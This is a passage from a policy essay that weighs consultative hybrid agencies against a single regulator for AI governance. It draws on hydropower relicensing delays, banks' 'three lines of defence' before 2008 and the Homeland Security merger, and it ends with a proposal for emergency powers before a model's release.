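The usual objection is that hybrids need more people to produce less work and leave nobody clearly in charge. Ord's costings give this some support, since only four of the 24 posts in the departmental units are for particular projects. Of the rest, eight are heads and 12 are mainly for coordination.

Dam licensing supports the case for consultation but also shows its drawbacks. Marten Law's *Hydropower relicensing set to triple prompting push for reform* lists the involvement of up to 11 federal agencies among the main causes of delay. It reports that the owners of 41 hydropower facilities applied to give up their licences over a decade, in large part because of the time and expense of renewing them. GAO's *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010) describes how Congress gave parties to a licensing case new procedural rights in 2005, partly so that they could contest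 the conditions that agencies impose.

Blurred responsibility can be more dangerous than delay. Many British banks used the "three lines of defence" system of risk management before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the system had given them a false sense of security, blurred responsibilities and left risk officers too weak to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

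Using a single body doesn't avoid the burden of coordination. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies turns a problem between them into a problem inside one of them. They give the example of the Department of Homeland Security, where disputes over drug investigations continued after the merger. A separate AI unit with no secondees has coordination problems too, because nobody uses its advice. Some of the burden is also intended. The energy regulator began to listen to the wildlife agencies partly because ignoring them had become more work.

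The blurring of responsibility is easier to fix if the government separates advice from decisions. The health minister can decide what hospitals do, the AI unit can advise, and an auditor can check whether the minister replied. If the minister rejects the advice and patients die, everyone can see that the decision was the minister's. In the banks, by contrast, the people who were supposed to object lacked the status to do it.

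This reply is weakest in an emergency. A government with 30 days before a model's release can't consult ten ministries in turn, and a right to reply within 30 days is useless if the release comes first. The law would have to name in advance one minister who can act alone for a short period, such as 60 days, and must then publish the reasons and answer the ministries that objected.
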